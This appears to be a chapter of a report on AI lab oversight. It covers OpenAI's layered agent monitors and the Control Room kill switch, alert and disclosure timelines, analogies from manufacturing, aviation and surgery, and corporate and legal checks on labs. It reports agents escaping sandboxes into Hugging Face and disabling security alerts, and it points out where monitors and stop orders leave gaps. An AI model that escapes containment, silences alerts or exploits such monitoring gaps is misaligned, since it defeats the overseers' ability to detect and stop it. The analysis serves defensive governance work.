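Checking a random sample of unflagged activity would help estimate how many problems the monitors miss. OpenAI does some of this, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. In the first layer of its monitoring, lightweight classifiers look for worrying patterns inside the model. A random 5% of the activity they don't flag goes to a second layer, where another AI model reviews the agent's reasoning and actions. If that sample turned up three real problems, the classifiers would have missed about 60 in all. The sample can't be used to estimate what the second layer misses, though. The most advanced training runs skip the classifiers and go straight to the second layer, so the sample doesn't help estimate how many problems are missed in those runs.

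OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists among its methods simulated attacks and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitors. The most convincing version would have outsiders design new escape attempts and run them unannounced, with the on-call staff responding as usual.

### From the decision to the machines

In November OpenAI introduced a central system for carrying out decisions to stop a run. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the model's output ends no more than 35 seconds after a decision to intervene.

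*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a service called Control Room that can stop research jobs. Each job gets an identification number, and whenever it asks a model for output, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. A researcher or a monitor can stop the job by having Control Room mark its number as terminated, which makes further requests fail. Every job that uses agents must also be linked to an approved safety case. If Control Room itself breaks down, all requests fail, so a fault in one service can halt research across the company. This is a safe way to fail, but it gives researchers a reason to ask for exceptions.

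The order stops the model from producing more output, but it may not stop everything the model has started. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the underlying research process may keep running. A program that an agent had already launched on someone else's server could presumably keep running too.

The slowest part of the response is likely to come before the order. OpenAI is moving towards reviewing its most advanced training runs at least every 30 minutes. If it only just met every target, up to 30 minutes would pass before a check, another 30 before a notification and another 30 before a pause, for a total of about an hour and a half. The 35 seconds would make little difference. That response would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took days to get from the internet into Hugging Face, but a faster attack could be over by then.

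An agent can also interfere with alerts. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts in October did so because a user had told it not to send Slack messages, and it took this to include monitoring notifications. Nothing in that account suggests a plan to escape, but an agent may block alerts by mistake, so they should travel by a route that the monitored agent cannot change.

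### Telling outsiders

People outside a lab may need a warning as urgently as its own responders do. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025, and announced a procedure for future ones. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. Cases ready for disclosure should become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer. An employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

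The targets are a clear improvement on waiting 11 months, but six business days is eight to ten calendar days, and 12 business days is at least 16. The clock also has to start when an employee flags the case, because if it starts only when reviewers call the case ready, a lab can meet every deadline and still delay handling an incident for months.

A public notice is also different from a warning to the victim. In a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI knew for weeks before it told the Australian government. Until an affected organisation knows, it cannot change its passwords, search its records or warn the people whose data is at risk. Each day of delay makes these steps less effective, even if the lab eventually publishes a full and honest account.

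Under OpenAI's disclosure rules, a case like this would probably go on the slowest track because it involves a third party. That is reasonable for publication, since revealing an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. The third party needs to be notified under a separate deadline, counted in hours. OpenAI promised in August to settle who decides on such notices, but without a deadline the discussion could still take weeks. A short first message could give the facts and say that the investigation is continuing.

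### Toyota's stop cord

Factories have long let junior staff stop expensive work. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, which turns on a light and calls a team leader. If the two of them fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that section, the line keeps moving; otherwise it stops. Most pulls are therefore requests for help, and the worker does not have to be sure that anything is seriously wrong.

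The best-known evidence comes from a General Motors plant in Fremont, California. GM closed it in 1982 after years of poor quality and bad labour relations. It reopened in 1984 as NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota that rehired most of the old workforce. John Shook, who helped Toyota set it up, later wrote that the plant's quality went from GM's worst to its best in a year, and that absenteeism fell from 20% or more to about 2%.

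The workers were largely the same, so their character cannot explain the earlier failures. But NUMMI changed its training, management and job security along with the cord, so nobody can tell how much the cord contributed. GM found the results hard to reproduce elsewhere. Jeffrey Liker, who studies Toyota, told the radio programme *This American Life* about a GM manager who was ordered to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make his own plant look the same. Photographs could not show him how a team leader responds when somebody pulls the cord.

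Like Toyota's cord, OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives people a little time to solve the problem before the work stops. At Toyota, the person doing the work usually starts the process, whereas OpenAI relies heavily on monitors and the responders they page. A researcher who has a bad feeling about a run, as OpenAI's testers did before the sycophantic update, also needs a way to call for help without first proving that a trigger applies.

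### Aviation's reporting system

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no way of passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares what it learns. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received well over a million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

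A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and it is not available to anyone with a violation in the previous five years.

The system makes it riskier for an employee to stay silent about an honest mistake than to report it. It also pools reports from different companies. If OpenAI had shared the May escape with other labs through such a system, Anthropic might have checked its own test environments two months earlier.

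The evidence that the system prevents accidents is less direct. Flying became much safer after 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. Like Edmondson's hospital error counts, the number of reports does not measure how often a problem occurs. The evidence is clearer that the system gets people to report problems, which is the step it was built to fix.

### The surgical checklist

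Surgery has firmer data on what happens when a safety practice spreads. The World Health Organization's 19-item checklist has a surgical team pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves and say what might go wrong.

Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals, in cities ranging from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

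Ontario then asked all its hospitals to use a checklist and publish how often they used it. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before and after its introduction at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The 30-day death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could easily be due to chance, and the complication rate hardly changed. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation.

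One explanation is that many Ontario teams filled in the form without having the conversation. In the first study, volunteer hospitals trained their staff, and local leaders introduced the checklist gradually. Pickering and colleagues (2013) watched 294 operations at five English hospitals and found that teams attempted the pause before the first cut in 87% of them, but went through all the information in only 55% of those pauses. Counting attempted pauses would have greatly overstated how often teams completed the check.

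There are other explanations. The eight-hospital study had no comparison group, and staff may have been more careful because researchers were watching. Many of its patients were in poorer hospitals, where there was more to improve. The Ontario study's margin of error includes a fall in deaths of up to a fifth, so a modest benefit is still possible, but a halving is very unlikely in hospitals like Ontario's.

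A later project in South Carolina supports the first explanation. Fourteen hospitals completed a voluntary programme that trained and coached teams in using the checklist. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% over three years, while the rate in the state's other hospitals rose slightly (Haynes et al., 2017). This isn't conclusive, because hospitals that finish a voluntary programme may already be better run.

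An AI lab's escalation protocol could repeat Ontario's experience. The lab might record that responders answered every page and closed every alert within 30 minutes, even if they had simply marked each alert as a false positive. To find out whether responders are investigating, somebody has to reread a sample of closed alerts or watch the responders work.

### Premortems and assigned dissent

Some methods are designed to bring out doubts before anyone raises an alarm. One is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. A team about to start a project imagines that the project has already failed. Each member privately writes down why, and the leader collects the reasons. Someone who might not want to criticise a colleague's plan can more easily explain a failure that everyone has agreed to imagine.

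Supporters often claim that this helps people find 30% more reasons for an outcome. The figure comes from an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), whose findings were narrower. People gave longer and more concrete explanations when they treated an event as certain, but whether they imagined it as past or future made little difference by itself. The researchers counted the reasons but did not check whether they were right.

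Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested premortems more directly by having students assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. This is useful if a team starts out overconfident, as people with a launch date often are. But the result doesn't show that premortems improve decisions, because they would lower confidence in a good plan too.

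Assigned dissent means giving one person the job of arguing against a plan. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students work on a strategy case. Expert judges rated the recommendations from groups with a devil's advocate higher than those from groups that aimed for consensus. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together.

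Real disagreement seems to work better than role-played disagreement. In experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), groups in which someone sincerely disagreed came up with more solutions, and more original ones, than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. People who listened to a devil's advocate also tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed, perhaps because they felt they had already considered the other side.

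OpenAI plans to attach a written dissent to each training run. These findings suggest that the dissent should come from someone who already has doubts about the run. If nobody does, a person from another team could work through the evidence alone and estimate the risk before seeing the training team's figure. Rotating the duty is easier to organise, but it will sometimes fall to people who think the run is safe.

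### False alarms, delay and blame

All these repairs produce more warnings, most of which will be false. Hospital staff call this problem alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from monitors in five San Francisco intensive care units over 31 days. They checked over 12,000 of the heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false. Experience with false alarms gives nurses a reason to react slowly to the next one, even though it may be real.

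The lab in the earlier example had 400 alerts a year, of which 8 came before real incidents. If responders judge 95% of those 8 correctly, they catch 7.6 incidents a year on average. A more sensitive monitor might double the alerts to 800 and give warning of 9 incidents. If the extra work lowered the responders' accuracy to 80%, they would catch only 7.2 on average, and the lab would be slightly less safe than before.

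OpenAI tries to avoid this by having AI reviewers investigate alerts before they reach a person. It lets its first classifiers raise false alarms, and later layers remove many of them. Responders then have fewer false alarms to check, but the filtering may also remove real ones. As CIOL points out, OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room to stop jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms, so outsiders cannot judge how well it balances avoiding false alarms against catching real problems.

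Delay is easier to estimate. If the lab's responders can clear nine in ten of the 392 false alerts within half an hour, the 30-minute rule will cause about 39 unnecessary pauses a year. If each pause lasts a day, the lab loses roughly five days for every real incident that an alert precedes. That delay is acceptable for a run that could attack another company but may be too long for a small experiment on a harmless model, so the triggers have to distinguish between levels of severity.

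Someone has to answer for those lost days, and the 30-minute rule helps because a responder who pauses a run is doing what the company asked. If managers still complain about each false alarm, responders will learn to find reasons to close alerts within the 30 minutes. The lab should also avoid punishing people who make an honest mistake and dismiss a real alert, because punishment would make their notes less candid.

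Pressure also builds after a pause, and a restart can come too early, as OpenAI's did in July. Whoever approves a restart should know why the work stopped and what has changed. The owner of the delayed project should not make this decision, because it is the lab's strictest test and the owner has the strongest reason to approve.

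## Risk officers, auditors, boards and the law

Escalation rules depend on the people who run a project, who also have the strongest reasons to make exceptions. Banks and many other companies therefore assign some checks to staff who don't work on the project or report to its managers. AI labs have copied parts of this arrangement, and several laws now require some of it.

### The three lines model

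The standard way to divide the work is the three lines model, which spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out what it would look like at an AI company:

1. The people who create a risk also manage it. At a lab these are the research leads and the executives above them.
2. A risk team and the company's lawyers advise the first group, monitor it and challenge it. A chief risk officer usually leads this work.
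3. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board.

Here, internal audit means a permanent unit that is separate from management. Directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from executives, so they need someone inside it who does not answer to those executives. Outside auditors can meet part of this need, but they see the company only occasionally, they may lack context, and a lab may not want to show them its secrets.

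The model is attractive mainly because it makes someone responsible for each risk. Without it, two teams can each assume the other is handling a risk, which may be why so many reviewers failed to stop Meta's chatbot rules.

Extra lines of defence add little if they all rely on the same report. Suppose a project team catches 80 of 100 serious problems and writes them up. A risk team that reads only the write-up can improve how the company handles those 80, but it will find none of the other 20. If auditors check the logs themselves and find half of the remaining problems, the total rises to 90.

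Critics have observed that second-line staff at banks may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. These staff may also be too close to the people they check, or know less than those people do. The extra lines of defence can then create false comfort, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", in a phrase Schuett quotes.

The model is far more widely used than the evidence for it justifies. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation used it, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence is about internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units did, but the survey did not measure whether risk actually fell.

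Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, thinks labs should have internal auditors, partly because dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone noticing. He accepts that auditors slow people down, can be won over by senior managers, and are useful only to the extent that they can spot bad practices. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) looks at how a lab could staff such a unit so that it is independent without putting secrets at risk. Few labs seem to have such a unit, judging by the policies that Stelling and colleagues scored.

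### Separating advice from decisions

The risk management framework by Campos and colleagues covers similar ground in more detail. Its governance part has six elements:

- Decisions: a named senior manager, the risk owner, is responsible for each risk and follows go/no-go rules that the company has agreed in advance.
- Advice and challenge: a chief risk officer runs the risk process, with a central team, but owns none of the risks.
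- Culture: leaders show by their own conduct that they want to hear about problems.
- Oversight: a committee of the board reviews senior managers' decisions about risk.
- Audit: internal and outside auditors test whether the whole process works.
- Transparency: the company tells outsiders about its risks, its governance and its incidents.

The most demanding of these is that the chief risk officer must not own any risks. Campos and colleagues want to avoid a conflict of interest, since an officer who has approved a launch will find it awkward to report that the launch was a mistake. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 broke this rule by having its Responsible Scaling Officer implement the policy and also giving the officer a say in releases. However, an officer with a say in the decision is harder to ignore.

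OpenAI has the opposite problem. Its Safety Advisory Group keeps advice and decisions apart, but leadership can decide without it.

### Four questions for any check

A check with an impressive title can still be weak, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each one. The table gives typical answers for a large company.

| Check | What it sees | Whom it reports to | What it can stop | Who can remove it |
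|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer | What project teams report, and whatever the officer's own staff measure | The chief executive, and the board's risk committee | Usually nothing directly | The chief executive |
| Internal audit | Any process or record in the company | The board's audit committee | Nothing | The audit committee |
| Outside auditor | What the contract allows | The board, and sometimes a regulator | Nothing, but it can refuse to sign off | Whoever hires it |
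| Board committee | Mostly what executives and auditors send it | The full board | Whatever the board has empowered it to stop | The full board |

A lab needs both auditors and a board committee. Auditors can look at almost anything but have almost no power to stop it. The committee may be able to stop a great deal, but it sees little firsthand, so auditors need to be able to report to it without going through the executives.

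### What happened at the banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether strong risk officers reduce a bank's risk. They scored the risk function of each of the 74 largest listed bank holding companies in the United States for every year. The score was higher if the bank had a chief risk officer, if that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. It also rose with the banking experience of the directors on the board's risk committee and with how often the committee met.

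Banks that scored well in 2006 went into the crisis with less exposure to risky mortgage-backed securities and had a smaller share of bad loans in 2007 and 2008. Over 2000–2008, a rise of one standard deviation in a bank's score went with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in its tail risk, meaning how far its shares fell on the stock market's worst days. If tail risk follows a bell curve, a fall that size would move a bank from the middle of the group to safer than about 73% of it. The article published in 2013, also called *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, extended the data to 1995–2010 and again found lower tail risk at banks with higher scores.

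Cautious banks might take fewer risks and also pay their risk officers well, in which case the officers may have had little effect on risk. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by comparing each bank with itself over time and controlling for its past risk. This helps, but a new, more careful chief executive could still have reduced risk and raised the officers' pay at the same time.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a better test possible by requiring listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the law forced to make these changes with banks that had already made them. It also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Neither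 the committees nor the officers had a measurable effect on risk, though one comparison found weak evidence that the officers increased it. Banks did mention risk more often in their annual reports, where the word appeared an average of 170 times for 2005 and 322 times for 2015.

These results are compatible because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power and standing the risk function had, whereas Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured only whether a bank had a risk officer or committee. A bank can obey the law by appointing a risk officer whom nobody has to listen to. The second study tested cause and effect more cleanly, but its results apply mainly to medium-sized banks near the legal thresholds. Together, the studies suggest that whether a lab has a risk officer matters less than the answers to the four questions.

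### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane as safe, but Boeing's own employees had done much of the checking. Some of them were authorised to approve designs on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

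These representatives had excellent access to information and the authority to withhold approval. A 2020 report by the House transportation committee describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS activating by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Several representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA.

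These representatives were much less independent. The FAA had once appointed such representatives itself and dealt with them directly, but from 2009 Boeing chose them and they reported to its managers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The FAA defended delegation by saying it could not do the work alone. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. American aviation had also become very safe while the FAA was delegating work, so delegation does not inevitably make flying unsafe. Congress accepted most of this argument. In 2020 it kept the system, but gave the FAA a say over who could be a representative and made it illegal for managers to interfere with representatives' work.

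AI labs do most of their own safety testing for the same reason: few outsiders have the skills or the access. Unlike Boeing's representatives, the staff who run these tests usually have no formal duty to anyone outside the company.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The first version of OpenAI's board committee on safety could hardly have acted as a check on the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he was a member. OpenAI (2024) announced in May that he would help to lead the committee, which could only make recommendations to the full board. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that he left it that September.

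The committee's powers became clearer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept control. The California Attorney General (2025) did not object to the change, and in return OpenAI signed an agreement that answers most of the four questions.

Under the agreement, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board. He also receives everything its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. But this covers only what reaches the directors, and in July 2026 even the leaders of incident response lacked facts that their own on-call staff knew. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by staff of two advocacy groups, points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee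 had heard about the earlier sandbox failures.

The campaign also found no public evidence that the non-profit has any staff to help with oversight. Committee members are part-time, so this is a serious gap. Yet the agreement requires the company to provide, free of charge, any staff and resources the non-profit reasonably needs, and the non-profit's board makes the final decision if they disagree. If the committee has no staff, the board has apparently not insisted on any.

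On paper, the committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model is below every danger threshold. OpenAI also promised it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the non-profit and the company. OpenAI has not published this contract. In September 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

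Kolter testified in the Musk case that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said it had also caused other delays by requesting more information, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that the committee's power to delay models is real, although the public does not know which models he meant or why the committee wanted to wait.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop training or internal use. It oversees "model development and deployment", but the strongest measure the agreement names is halting a release. That measure would not have applied to the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because there was no release to halt.

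### Two boards with nearly the same members

The agreement does not settle who can remove members of the committee. Normally the board that creates a committee also chooses its members, and almost every director of the foundation, including Altman, is also a director of the company. OpenAI has to notify the attorney general before making a material change to the committee's authority, but not before replacing the people on it.

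This overlap weakens every power the non-profit has over the company. The foundation's board can dismiss the company's directors, for example, but most of its members would be dismissing themselves. The two boards could still disagree, but directors who have just approved a plan at one board's meeting are unlikely to veto it at the other's.

When OpenAI's directors decide a question of safety or security, the law requires them to consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. Anyone who serves on the boards of both the company and the nonprofit that controls it must take yearly training on these duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. But OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a safety or security question, so it is unclear whether a decision about how many chips to give a safety team would qualify or would be an ordinary budget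 matter.

Not For Private Gain also objects that two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond to questions about how it would keep the foundation independent.

OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director would join Kolter in serving only on the foundation's board. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano, a safety researcher, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He also joined the committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

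The foundation did not say whether his appointment was meant to fulfil this promise. The appointment seems to satisfy the version in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which requires two directors who are not on the company's board. California's version refers to a "current" director of the non-profit, which could mean someone already serving in October 2025.

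Christiano will be hard to dismiss as a board member who is simply friendly to OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to make the risk acceptable. He added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge labs by conduct that outsiders can verify.

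He also keeps a post at the government body that tests AI models, where he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports criticism that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation. His recusal limits that danger but also deprives the government of an expert evaluator.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, defended the 2025 settlement over OpenAI's restructuring, saying it puts safety and security first. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the company's first plan, which would have ended the non-profit's control. These critics became more worried when Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the non-profit, testified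 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the non-profit as a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about who does safety research, so he may not have been thinking about oversight.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's outside check on its board is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would eventually elect a majority. The trustees themselves own no Anthropic shares. Christiano, one of the first trustees, left in 2024 to join the government.

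| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | What the company's board sees, and any extra safety information its directors receive | Regular briefings, notice of major corporate changes, and outside reviews of Risk Reports if it asks for them |
| Whom it reports to | The foundation's board | Nobody in the company |
| What it can stop | Releases, and possibly more under an unpublished contract | Going ahead on the argument that rivals have already created the danger |
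| Who can remove it | Probably the foundation's board | Other trustees choose successors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust |

The Trust is more independent than OpenAI's committee. Its members do not sit on Anthropic's board, serve one-year terms, and elect their own successors, so a chief executive cannot simply replace a trustee they dislike. Campos and colleagues cite it as an example of a body outside the board that can do the board's oversight work.

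The Trust is also further from daily decisions than a committee that reviews each major release, which can delay one for a week to ask for more data. The Trust has a veto only in a particular case. Otherwise it acts mainly by choosing directors, which is slow and has little bearing on any one model.

Critics have focused on the shareholders' power to change the Trust. Anthropic has said that shareholders can amend it without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees, and that the required majority rises as the Trust gains power. But Anthropic did not publish the percentages when it announced this, so outsiders could not tell whether a few big investors could amend the Trust together. Anthropic argues that the Trust is an experiment and that a company needs some way to correct an experiment that goes wrong. That is reasonable, but the trustees would be least secure when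 they stood in the way of a model that would make investors a lot of money.

### What the law requires inside a lab

The European Union has the most detailed rules on internal governance. Under its AI Act, companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show this by following a Code of Practice from July 2025. Companies that sign the Code's chapter on safety and security agree to assign responsibility for overseeing how the company handles these risks, owning each risk, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and assuring the board or another independent body that the process works. This is close to the three lines model with a board above it, and internal auditors are an obvious choice for providing the assurance.

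Signatories also agree to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. The signs of such a culture listed in the Code are that leaders set the tone, staff can challenge decisions, incentives do not reward excessive risk-taking, and staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to. The survey is the most useful of these because a regulator could ask for the results. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in another way.

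California's SB 53 leaves more to the companies. Large developers must publish a framework that describes their internal governance practices. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

A company that can be fined for breaking its own safety framework has a reason to promise less in it. The campaign Not For Private Gain sees this in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, where it could not find the older Preparedness Framework's commitments to stop further development at the Critical level and to have the Safety Advisory Group judge safeguards. OpenAI still has both frameworks, but it risks a fine under SB 53 mainly for breaking the newer, weaker one. One argument for leaving the stricter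 commitments out of that framework is that a company that could be fined for breaking any of its ambitious promises would soon stop making them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's law closely, but developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will supervise them.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires audits from 2028. How much the audits achieve will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants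 then polluted less. Smokestack emissions are much easier to recheck than a lab's safety decisions, but an auditor in Illinois who depends on the lab for next year's contract would have the same reason to be lenient.

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but it can still change what companies do. According to Zvi, OpenAI presented its four embedded assessors as a way of carrying it out.

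### Models that never leave the lab

Some of the European duties may not apply to the models that worry safety researchers most. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. A lab could therefore argue that the rules do not cover a model it uses only for its own research, because it never placed that model on the market. The Act's introductory text supports this argument by excluding models that a company uses for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

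One good reply is that a model used internally to write the code for a lab's products, or to produce training data for its next model, may well be essential to a service the lab sells. Another is that once a lab releases a model, its duty to assess risk covers the model's whole life, including the time before release. Neither reply helps much with a prototype that a lab uses for experiments and then shuts down.

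California's law deals with this more directly. It requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of this risk, normally every three months. The state sees only the lab's own summary, but it should at least learn that the lab has assessed the risk while the model is still in use.
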